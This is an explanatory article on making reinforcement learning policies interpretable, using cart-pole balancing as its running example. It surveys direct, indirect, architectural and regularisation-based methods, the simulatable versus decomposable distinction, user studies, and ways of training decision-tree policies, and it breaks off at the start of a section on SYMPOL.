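# Four Routes to Interpretable Policies in Reinforcement Learning: Direct, Indirect, Architectural and Regularisation-Based

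## What is a policy in reinforcement learning, and what are the four routes to a readable one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be a formula, a flow chart, a table with one row per situation, or a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. Neural networks have produced the field's best-known successes, in board games, video games and robotics, but nobody can tell what rule a large network follows by looking at its weights. Interpretable reinforcement learning is the search for policies that people can read and that still collect nearly as much reward as neural networks do.

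The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent normally knows neither P nor r and has to learn from experience. It often observes only part of the state. For example, a single photograph of a moving cart shows where the cart is but not how fast it is going.

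A policy π maps each state or observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The total reward it collects is its return. For an episode of H steps, Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, write the expected return as

J(π) = E[ r(S₁, A₁) + r(S₂, A₂) + … + r(S_H, A_H) ]

where the average runs over the starting state and over all the chance in the transitions and the policy. For tasks with no fixed end they multiply the reward at step h by γ^(h−1), where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

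Return depends on the whole policy, because an action in one state changes which states come next. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT* that tuning a policy on a fixed list of states and correct answers is therefore not enough. The Q-function accounts for this dependence when it scores a single action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The Q-function also implicitly contains a policy, which is to take the available action with the highest Q-value. Some deep learning algorithms train a network to compute Q and others train one to output the action, but both kinds of network are hard for a reader to interpret.

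### Balancing a pole on a cart

The example used throughout is a cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. The agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. In *Cart Pole*, from the Gymnasium library of standard test tasks, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) from vertical, when the cart's centre passes 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. The highest possible return is 500, and without discounting the Q-value of "push left" is the number of steps the agent can expect to last if it pushes left now.

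Here is a complete policy for this task, with angles to the right counted as positive:

Push right if angle + 0.5 × angular velocity is greater than 0; otherwise push left.

Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and is swinging back to the left at 0.2 radians per second, so its angular velocity is −0.2. The score is 0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so the policy pushes left. This makes physical sense because the pole is already swinging back, and a push to the right would speed up the swing.

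A decision tree with three tests can do the same job:

1. Is the angle greater than 0? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
2. Is the angular velocity greater than −0.1? If yes, push right. If no, push left.
3. Is the angular velocity greater than 0.1? If yes, push right. If no, push left.

For the same state, the angle of 0.05 leads to test 2, where −0.2 is not greater than −0.1, so the tree also pushes left. The two policies disagree at an angle of 0.15 with the same angular velocity, where the linear score is +0.05, so the linear policy pushes right while the tree still pushes left. The linear policy's boundary between "left" and "right" is slanted, and a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate a slant with steps. Adding leaves (the end points of the tree, which hold the actions) makes the steps finer but the tree longer.

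A reader can also find a fault in both of these policies without running an episode. Neither has a term for the cart's position, so nothing in them stops the cart from drifting off the end of the track while the pole stays upright.

A small neural network for the same task might have four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and two outputs, which gives it 4,610 adjustable numbers. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all four state variables and applies a nonlinear function to it. Each unit in the second does the same with all 64 results from the first. A person could work through the 4,500 or so multiplications behind one push by hand and learn what the network does in that one state. They still wouldn't know at what angle the push changes direction, or whether the cart's position matters.

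But a policy's readability depends on its size as much as its form. A network with a few hidden units may be easy enough to follow, while a very deep tree is not. Hector Kohler and colleagues, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), therefore compared policy classes over a range of sizes, with trees of 4 to 128 nodes and networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units each. (A policy class is the set of all policies of one form, such as all trees with at most 16 leaves.) Layout matters too. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Andrew Silva and colleagues wrote out a cart-pole network as a decision aid for people, and the result was "exceptionally complicated" even though the network had no hidden layer and no nonlinear functions.

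### Interpretability and post-hoc explanation

One response to an unreadable policy is to put a readable one in control. The other is to leave the network in control and explain it afterwards, for example with a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected an action, or with a simpler model that imitates the network. The literature often uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish them. They treat interpretability as a quality of the model itself, and explainability as involving an external method, usually applied after training, that offers insight into the model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes components that are interpretable by design from components that a surrogate model makes understandable.

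The distinction matters in practice because the same tree can be used either to explain a network or to replace it. Suppose someone fits the three-test tree above to a trained network, and in some state the tree picks "left" while the network picks "right". If the network is in control, the cart goes right, and a reader who relied on the tree expected the wrong move. If the tree is in control, the cart goes left as the reader expected, and the only remaining question is whether left was a good move. So an explanatory tree needs high fidelity, meaning that it picks the network's action in as many states as possible. A tree that replaces the network needs a high return, and can disagree with the network wherever this doesn't lower the return.

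Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that explanation methods which score the importance of each input cannot capture a network's full complexity and can mislead the people who use them. On the pole task, such a method might correctly report that angle and angular velocity matter most, as they do in both small policies above, but a reader still could not predict the next push. Unlike readable policies, however, explanations leave the network in control, so no return is lost.

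### Three parts of an agent, four families of methods

The division into four routes comes from a survey by Glanois and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024. The survey treats a readable decision rule as only one of three parts of a readable agent. The first part is meaningful inputs, since a tree that tests "feature 17 > 0.3" doesn't help a reader the way a tree of the same shape that tests "angle > 0" does. The second is an intelligible model of the environment and the task, if the agent has one. On the pole task, this model would predict how the cart and pole move after a push and include the reward of 1 per step. The third is decision-making, which is the survey's main focus. For each part, the survey grades methods using categories that include simulatable (a person can run through the whole model) and decomposable (each piece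 has a graspable meaning).

Within decision-making, the survey distinguishes four families of methods. The direct approach searches for a good policy within a class that the designer has chosen as readable. For example, Silva and colleagues use gradient methods to train a differentiable tree, whose tests are smooth functions, and then convert these into ordinary yes-or-no tests. Their full cart-pole tree was readable enough for people to see that two of its tests were unnecessary, since each led to the same push whatever the answer.

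The indirect approach trains an unreadable policy, the teacher, with any efficient algorithm and then fits a readable one, the student, to replace it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, did this for pole balancing. Their teacher was a network with a perfect average return of 500, and the tree they fitted to its actions averaged 488. They let the tree grow to up to 1,024 leaves, far more than the task needs, and then pruned it. One late step reduced it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

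With architectural inductive bias, the policy remains a neural network, but its designer builds in structure meant to make part of the computation readable. One agent in the survey plays from images by selecting a few patches and passing only those to its controller. An observer can see which parts of the image the controller received, but not what it does with them.

Intelligibility-driven regularisation also keeps the network, but adds a penalty to the training objective to make it easier to read. Tree regularisation, for instance, steers training toward networks whose decisions a small decision tree can approximate closely. Glanois and colleagues found so little work of this kind in deep reinforcement learning that they included methods from other areas of machine learning, including tree regularisation.

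The direct and indirect routes can be used in classical reinforcement learning, without a neural network. Older direct methods grew a decision tree for the Q-function using algorithms borrowed from supervised learning. For the indirect route, Vos and Verwer obtained their teacher by value iteration, a classical algorithm that repeatedly updates a table of state values until they are consistent with one another, and then fitted trees to the resulting Q-values. The architectural and regularisation routes change a network's wiring and its training objective, respectively, and the survey introduces both with the qualifier "in deep RL". According to the survey, the boundaries in such classifications are not completely sharp, and other authors have classified the field differently.

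### Approximation error and optimisation error

A readable policy often collects less reward than the best possible policy, and there are two different reasons why it might. Write J(best) for the expected return of the best policy of any form, J(best in class) for that of the best policy in the readable class, and J(found) for that of the policy a method actually delivers. Then

J(best) − J(found) = [J(best) − J(best in class)] + [J(best in class) − J(found)]

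The first bracket is the approximation error, the loss that remains because no policy in the class is good enough. The second is the optimisation error, the loss from failing to find a better policy that the class contains. Neither bracket can be negative. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) has the same first term, defined as the smallest loss attainable in a policy class, and notes that it can be zero if the class is rich enough. Long and Han also separate out an estimation error, the loss from having only finitely many samples. The formula above includes that loss in the second bracket, since a method that lacks data also fails to find the best policy in its class.

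An experiment usually measures only the total loss. Splitting it requires knowing exactly the best return that the policy class can reach. Ringer and Tokic's first pole-balancing tree fell 12 short of the maximum return of 500, but nobody computed the best return for a tree of that size, so we can't tell how much of the 12 is due to the tree's size and how much to failing to find the best tree of that size. The tree's return also varied considerably between episodes, with a spread of 59.

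Vos and Verwer have such answers for some small problems. They gave a solver the full description of the Markov decision process, and it searched for the best decision tree of depth 3, which has at most eight leaves, until it could prove that no better one existed. One of their test problems was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. The best depth-3 tree scored 0.96. VIPER, an indirect method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, produced a tree of the same depth that scored 0.67. The approximation error is therefore 0.04 and VIPER's optimisation error 0.29, so nearly nine-tenths of VIPER's loss came from the method rather than from the limit on tree size. On another problem, built around the exclusive-or function,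 the best tree scored 1.00 and VIPER 0.34, so the whole loss was optimisation error.

Reducing approximation error requires enlarging the class, with more leaves or richer tests, which makes the policy harder to read. Optimisation error can be reduced without making the policy harder to read, but this takes a better search, and the search is hard. Vos and Verwer estimate that even the small Frozen Lake, with 16 states, has some ten billion possible depth-3 trees. Their solver handled that case in two seconds, but within two hours it could prove its tree optimal on only 7 of 13 problems.

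Copying a better teacher may not solve the problem either. Xiong and colleagues argue that the best readable policy may behave quite differently from the best unrestricted one, and that a small tree trained to imitate a complicated teacher can use up its few leaves on decisions that hardly affect the return.

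## When is a policy simulatable, and when only decomposable?

Someone reading a pole-balancing policy might want to work out the next push from the current state, or to say what each number in the policy stands for. Being able to do one doesn't guarantee the other. The terms for these two properties, "simulatable" and "decomposable", come from general machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and described three levels at which a model can be transparent.

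A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data, but deep learning has no such guarantee.

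Lipton wrote about supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers, and deliberately excluded reinforcement learning. Glanois and colleagues applied the three definitions to reinforcement learning, but they make little use of algorithmic transparency because their subject is the trained policy. A three-test tree for the pole task is equally easy to read whether an engineer wrote it or an algorithm extracted it from a network whose training nobody fully understands.

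### Following one decision or reading the whole policy

Lipton noticed that a model's simulatability could be judged by its total size or by the amount of computation needed to produce a single output. The difference is clearest in decision trees, where the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to a leaf.

For many models other than trees, a single decision uses nearly the whole policy. The linear pole-balancing policy, which pushes right if angle + 0.5 × angular velocity is greater than 0, consists of one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, and every push uses all three. The small neural network for the same task uses nearly all of its 4,610 numbers for every push. A tree uses only some of its tests for each decision. The three-test tree uses two per push, and the share of tests skipped grows quickly as trees get larger.

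A tree with 1,800 yes-or-no tests, all on quantities the reader understands, such as the cart's position or the pole's angle, has 1,801 leaves. If the tree is balanced, no path needs more than 11 tests, because 11 answers can distinguish 2,048 leaves. A patient reader could trace how the policy chooses one push in a minute or so, but reading the whole policy would mean going through 1,801 paths. If the tree is instead a decision list, where each test either ends in an action or leads to the next test, choosing a single push could take all 1,800 tests.

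The relevant measure depends on what the reader wants to know. An operator who wants to know why the cart has just moved left needs only one path, while an inspector who wants to be sure that the policy never drives the cart off the track needs to consider all of them.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that people's estimates of it could differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that, on either measure, a very deep tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

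A reinforcement learning policy acts repeatedly, which adds a difficulty Lipton didn't have to consider. A person who can work out the next push can't say where the cart will be 200 steps later without also working out how the cart and pole move. Glanois and colleagues observe that a reinforcement learning system that is simulatable throughout would need simple inputs, a simple description of the task and possibly of the environment's dynamics, and a simple decision rule. They think this may be hard in practical problems.

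### Is every simulatable policy also decomposable?

Lipton lists the three levels separately. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest them, so every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. They exclude rule systems with too many rules from the simulatable class, but include a neural network made of a single perceptron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs.

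The 1,800-test tree is decomposable, since each test makes sense by itself, but it is not simulatable as a whole. The scheme allows this because it requires simulatable models to be decomposable, but not the reverse.

A rule with an obscure input is harder to fit in. Suppose a policy for the pole task is

Push right if 1.7 × z − 0.4 is greater than 0; otherwise push left.

Here z is a number that a neural network computes from a camera image, and nobody knows what it represents. If z is 0.3, the score is 1.7 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.11, and the policy pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can simulate this rule, but it is not decomposable, because a reader who doesn't know what z means can't interpret its weight of 1.7 either. Lipton explicitly says that decomposability rules out models with anonymous or highly engineered features.

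*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) contains a rule very close to this one. The paper trained agents to play MsPacman, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. A neural network condensed the screen images into 16 numbers, called features, and *ReShap* then fitted decision trees that choose an action from them. In one worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above its threshold (6.81 against 0.81), while feature 7 (0.00 against 1.97) and feature 11 (11.71 against 20.08) are below theirs. A language model used to put this decision into words could only repeat these comparisons, and its explanation didn't mention ghosts or pellets.

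The same method gave a much more readable tree for LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft softly by firing its engines. The inputs in this task are physical quantities. In one state, the tree tests the vertical velocity, the angular velocity, and the vertical velocity again, then fires the main engine because the craft is falling too fast. Both decisions take three tests in the printed trees, and a reader can follow either, but only the LunarLander tree gives a reason that a person could agree or disagree with.

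One way to defend the nested scheme is to count the image-processing network as part of the policy. The rule with z is then not simulatable either, because nobody can calculate the push from the camera image by hand. This defence works for MsPacman, but not for a policy whose raw inputs are unlabelled, such as readings from undocumented sensors. That policy has no hidden network, and the reader can do the whole calculation without understanding any of it.

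The other defence is to define simulation more strictly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require a simulatable model to be self-contained enough for a person to "think and reason about it as a whole". A person can calculate with z but can hardly reason about it, for instance by predicting what the policy would do if the pole leaned a little further. If simulation includes this kind of understanding, simulatable policies are decomposable by definition. But the concept then loses its main attraction, which is that researchers can test simulatability by giving people inputs and checking their answers.

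On Lipton's definitions, the two properties are independent. The three-test tree for the pole task has both, a large neural network has neither, the rule with z is only simulatable, and the 1,800-test tree is only decomposable, at least if simulating a policy means reading all of it. The two papers also define algorithmic transparency, the training level, differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it mainly as the user's ability to understand how the model turns an input into an output, which makes it a plausible minimum requirement for the other levels. Lipton applies the term to the learning algorithm, and a learning process that nobody understands can still produce a readable tree.

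Decomposability has a weakness even when all the inputs are meaningful. Lipton warns that a linear model's weights can change with the choice of inputs. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

The linear pole-balancing policy shows the same effect. Suppose the state listed the pole's previous angle instead of its angular velocity. With steps of 0.02 seconds, angular velocity is roughly the latest change in angle divided by 0.02, so "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity" becomes "26 × angle − 25 × previous angle". The pushes are nearly the same. Each part still has a meaning, but the reader has to consider the parts together, because someone who looked at the large negative weight alone might conclude that the policy pushes the cart away from a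 leaning pole.

### How the survey labels the four families

Glanois and colleagues label most of the methods they review. The table below lists the policy labels from their 2021 preprint, with a short description of each form.

| Family | Form of policy or method | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Decision trees | Simulatable |
| Direct | Formulas | Decomposable |
| Direct | Fuzzy controllers (if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true) | Decomposable |
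| Direct | Logic rules, including chains of rules | Decomposable |
| Direct | Programs | Decomposable |
| Direct | Graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) | Decomposable |
| Indirect | Mostly trees and programs | No label table |
| Architectural | Graph neural networks (which pass information between linked entities) | Partly decomposable |
| Architectural | Networks with wiring that imitates logical inference | Weakly and partly decomposable |
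| Architectural | Networks with attention | Partly decomposable, partly explainable |
| Regularisation | Penalties for erratic behaviour or for badly aligned internal states, in deep reinforcement learning | Weak |
| Regularisation | Sparsity penalties, model compression, legible-motion penalties and tree regularisation, from other fields | Weak |

The indirect family has no label table and hardly needs one, since it mostly produces the same classes of policy as the direct family, such as trees. But without labels, readers may miss a practical difference between the families, because a tree that closely copies a complicated neural network may need to be large.

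The label "weak" for regularisation seems to describe how much the method guarantees rather than how readable its best results are. Glanois and colleagues describe tree regularisation as aiming for networks that a person can simulate, yet still label it weak. They explain that regularisation in general can't guarantee a readable network because a penalty doesn't restrict which networks training can produce.

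The main problem with the labels is that they apply to whole classes of policies. Glanois and colleagues accept Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks, yet in their table for the direct family they label every tree method "simulatable", whatever the size of the trees it produces. They label the formulas "decomposable", although one of the methods in that row limited its formulas to six symbols in total, counting operators, constants and variables. A person can evaluate a formula of that length with school algebra. By these labels the 1,800-test tree is simulatable and the linear pole-balancing formula is only decomposable, when it should be the reverse.

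The labels also aren't always consistent with one another. Among methods that describe the world in terms of objects and their relations, Glanois and colleagues label trees simulatable if the tests use first-order logic, which makes statements about objects, but decomposable in one case where the tests use higher-order logic, which also makes statements about properties and relations. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that knowing a policy is a tree isn't enough to determine its label.

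Other researchers have labelled similar models differently. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods for tabular data and gave each one a primary kind of interpretability. They agree that trees are simulatable. But they also label symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, as simulatable, whereas formulas are decomposable in the survey. They label linear models decomposable, while Glanois and colleagues use small linear models as an example of simulatable ones. Both choices are valid, because a short formula with meaningful inputs has both properties and each paper's table lists only one. Billa and colleagues consider interpretability too hard to compare objectively across different types of model, so they use structural measures such as tree size instead of ranking methods by label.

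### Labelling the parts of an agent separately

As a partial remedy, the survey by Glanois and colleagues separately labels a reinforcement learning system's inputs, its model of the environment and task, and its decision-making. They argue that applying Lipton's definitions to the system as a whole yields no interesting insights.

In a method by Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), a neural network turns raw observations into symbols, and a program uses them to choose actions. The inputs are not interpretable, but the reward and the decision-making are simulatable. In a method by Degris and colleagues (2006), the agent learns a model of its environment as decision trees. The inputs are simple and the reward is simulatable, but the environment model and the decision-making are only decomposable.

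Separate labels remove most of the disagreement about nesting. We can say that the rule with z has an uninterpretable input and a simulatable decision rule, rather than choosing one word for both. The two trees by Qian and colleagues rightly get different descriptions, because the MsPacman tree has obscure inputs and the LunarLander tree has meaningful ones. For the pole task, the labels would make clear that someone who has the three-test tree can work out the next push but has no model of how the cart will respond.

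The labels don't account for size. A tree with three tests and a tree with 1,800 would still get the same label for decision-making, unless the label also included the number of tests and the length of the longest path. The labels also remain a matter of judgement. Glanois and colleagues call the environment model in Degris and colleagues' method decomposable when they discuss the method as an example, but they call the same trees simulatable in their overview of environment models.

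Whether a policy is intelligible can also depend on the reader. Glanois and colleagues write mostly from the system designer's point of view, and acknowledge that a user or a legislator may find different things intelligible. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability. They credit linear regression with all three levels of transparency, but add that people without technical training may still need a visual explanation of it.

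### What happens when people try to read formulas and policies

Researchers can settle some of these questions by giving people a model and testing what they can do with it. Such studies are expensive, so many measure the model's size or running time instead. Three user studies are relevant to the difference between simulatable and decomposable models, though only two of them used policies.

The largest study used mathematical formulas. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, found no standard procedure for measuring simulatability or decomposability, so they devised an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered four questions about each property, choosing from four options each time, and rated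 their confidence in each answer.

The simulatability questions asked for a formula's output, or for the graph that matched it. One example used (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost −1, so the answer is −41. The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range while any others stay fixed. One asked about 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. Plugging in a single value of x wouldn't reveal the correct answer, which is that the formula stays within bounds but is not always defined. The sine is negative for part of that range, and a negative number has no real square root.

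This second kind of question is closer to what someone inspecting a policy needs to answer. Knowing the angle at which the push changes direction is more useful than knowing the push at an angle of 0.05.

The quiz drew 334 responses in about 35 days, which makes 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with similar structure and gave each group a score: the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then fitted a simple equation to predict the score:

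score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

Length mattered much less than the kind of operation. Including one more variable in a sum adds two symbols and one operation, and lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the sum lowers it by 4.1 points, and taking the square root of that sine lowers it by another 8.6. The expression in the linear pole-balancing policy, which has five symbols and two arithmetic operations, would score about 77. So a count of symbols, the usual measure of a formula's complexity, does not capture much of what makes formulas hard for people.

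The equation is only a rough guide, since it explains about half of the variation between groups and has an average error of 26%. It also can't show whether simulating a formula is easier or harder than decomposing it, because the researchers pooled both kinds of answer and assumed they were equally good measures. They recruited through university departments, a mathematics forum on Reddit, and Twitter, and had too few respondents, too unevenly spread in expertise, to analyse experts and beginners separately. The variables in the formulas had names like x₁ and x₂, and by Lipton's definition, formulas with anonymous inputs are not decomposable at all. The quiz therefore tested whether people understood the calculations, but not whether they understood the inputs.

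*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* directly compared readable policies with a neural network in a user study. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three decision aids for the pole task: a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified network. With each aid, participants worked out what the policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the aid was. The researchers also timed them.

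Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and were significantly faster with them. The differences in time were also consistent from person to person. The statistical test ranks the three aids by each participant's speed and compares the rankings. With 15 people, its highest possible value is 30, when everyone has the same ranking, and the result was 26.

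The comparison favoured the network in one respect. The tree and the list were policies from Silva and colleagues' own experiments, but they had replaced the network's weights with much simpler ones to make the arithmetic easier. When they showed participants the full network after the questionnaire, participants consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. On the other hand, the study reports ratings and times but not how often people got the action right, so a quick wrong answer with the tree would count in its favour. The result supports the common view that a small tree is easier to follow than a network. But because the study tested only one example of each form, it can't show how large a tree would have to be before people preferred a compact network, and Lipton's argument depends on that comparison.

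In the most recent study, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to read a tree for MsPacman. Over four questions, participants saw states from the game along with the tree and had to infer the tree's action. The researchers recorded each answer and the time it took, and at the end asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but the evidence for this is thin. They present accuracy, response times and trust ratings only as charts, and give no percentages or averages in the text. Participants read only one kind of policy, so even a high share of correct answers wouldn't show that the tree was easier to follow than one of the study's linear models or a small network. The researchers acknowledge that one game and one policy are a narrow basis, and that the 16 inputs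 have no clear meaning. Participants could therefore answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds, without understanding why Ms. Pac-Man turned left.

The questions also seem to belong to a different tree, or to inputs on a different scale. The researchers say they based the questions on the tree in their paper, which begins by testing feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The missing features probably weren't meant to be zero, because one question lists a feature whose value is zero. Most of the values are in the hundreds or thousands, up to about 24,500, while the thresholds in the worked example range from 0.81 to 20.08.

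Even if participants did see the printed tree, it had been cut to three levels to fit on the page. Qian and colleagues found that the full tree's return nearly matched that of the neural network it imitates, but they don't report a return for the shortened tree.

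## How can a decision tree policy be trained directly?

The direct approach searches among small trees for one that collects a high return, without first training a neural network for the tree to imitate. Researchers have had to modify the tree, the training algorithm or the problem, because the usual methods for training neural networks don't work on ordinary trees and those for training trees don't suit reinforcement learning.

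### Why trees are hard to train

Gradient methods adjust each number in a model in whichever direction improves the result. This doesn't work on the pole-balancing tree, where one test is whether the angular velocity is greater than −0.1. In a state where the angular velocity is −0.2, moving the threshold from −0.1 to −0.11 leaves the answer at "no" and the push at "left". The push changes abruptly when the threshold passes −0.2. Everywhere else the slope is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold.

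Trying trees one by one takes too long. For a stock-keeping problem with 101 states and 100 actions, Vos and Verwer put the number of possible depth-3 trees at about 10³⁰. Supervised learning usually uses greedy algorithms such as CART, which picks the test that looks best at the root, keeps it, and moves down to the next test. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that such locally optimal choices often lead to a poor tree overall. In the classic example, the exclusive-or function, the right answer depends on whether exactly one of two quantities is high. Neither quantity helps by itself, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either as the first test.

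CART also needs a fixed list of examples with correct answers, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have. If the root test of the pole tree changes, the cart ends up in different states, and the lower tests may no longer suit them.

### Fitting a tree to the Q-function

The classical solution is to turn the task into a series of ordinary regression problems. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel took this route in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their method, fitted Q iteration, works as follows:

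1. Collect a batch of experience, where each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
2. Fit a regression tree that predicts the reward from the state and action.
3. Replace each target with the reward plus γ times the highest value that the current tree predicts for the next state.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets, and repeat from step 3.

On the pole task, every target in the first round is 1. With γ = 0.99, the second-round targets are 1.99, or 1 if the push ended the episode. Each further round adds reward from one more step ahead to the targets. The batch never changes, so any regression method can be used, and no gradient has to pass through the tree's tests.

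The final tree predicts Q-values, and the agent acts by comparing the predictions for "left" and "right". Such a tree tends to be larger than a policy needs to be. A pole leaning slightly to the right and one leaning far to the right may both call for a push to the right, but the agent can expect to last longer from the first state, so an accurate Q-tree has to separate the two. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) note in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* that Ernst and his co-authors weren't aiming for interpretability and that their method produces rather large trees even on simple problems. Silva and colleagues write in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* that refitting the tree from scratch is inefficient on realistic tasks and may never converge.

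### Soft trees and hardening

Silva and colleagues made the tree itself differentiable. In their soft tree, a test looks at all the features at once and gives an answer between 0 and 1:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of features, β holds one weight per feature, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer switches from 0 to 1. The tree averages the results of both branches, giving the "true" branch a weight of μ and the "false" branch 1 − μ.

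A soft tree for the pole task might have a single test that gives angle a weight of 1 and angular velocity a weight of 0.5, with φ = 0 and α = 10. Its "true" leaf pushes right with probability 0.99 and its "false" leaf with probability 0.01. In the earlier example, where the pole leans right by 0.05 radians but is swinging back, β·x is −0.05, so μ is about 0.38 and the tree pushes left with probability 0.62. A small change in φ or in either weight changes this probability slightly, so a gradient method can train the tree.

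The gradient could come from Q-learning, which adjusts the leaves and tests so that the tree predicts returns, or from a policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Silva and colleagues compared the two on a chain of four states where the ideal threshold is 2.5. They gave the tree a single test and fixed its leaves at suitable values, so that only the threshold was left to learn. The Q-learning update was zero at five thresholds, only one of them correct, and training could stall at any of them. The policy gradient update was zero at only one threshold, about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. Based on this very small case, the researchers used policy gradients for everything else.

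A trained soft tree is still hard to read, because every test mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision, so Silva and colleagues harden it. They keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test, divide the threshold by that weight, and replace the smooth output with yes or no. They also reduce each leaf to its most probable action.

Hardening can reverse a decision. In the pole example, angle has the larger weight, so the test becomes "angle greater than 0". The angle is 0.05, so the hardened tree pushes right, where the soft tree would probably have pushed left. The same happens in every state where the pole leans one way but is swinging back fast enough to change the sign of the score. The hardened tree doesn't test speed, so it keeps pushing until the pole passes the vertical, by which time the pole may be moving too fast to catch.

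The outcome of hardening can also depend on the units. If the angle is measured in degrees, the same soft test has a weight of about 0.017 for angle and still 0.5 for angular velocity. The soft policy behaves as before, but hardening now keeps angular velocity instead of the angle.

The loss in practice varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the average returns Silva and colleagues report for their best agents. In the wildfire task, two drones track spreading fires. The StarCraft II task is a small battle from the strategy game.

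| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Hardening the tree barely reduced its performance on cart pole, and in the wildfire task even the hardened tree was much better than the network. On Lunar Lander, however, hardening dropped the best policy's score to far below zero. Decision lists trained in the same way also performed worse once hardened. On StarCraft II, the soft list had the highest return of any agent, 11.3, but the hardened list's return was only 0.7.

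Other researchers have had worse results with the method. Vos and Verwer tried it on their 13 test problems and left it out of their analysis because it did no better than a random policy. When a group at Mannheim hardened soft trees for cart pole, the average return fell from 500 to 128. A soft tree's return is therefore a poor guide to the hardened tree's return.

### Keeping the tree hard during training

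Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) report the Mannheim experiment in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their own method, SYMPOL, avoids hardening because its tree uses yes-or-no tests on single features throughout training.

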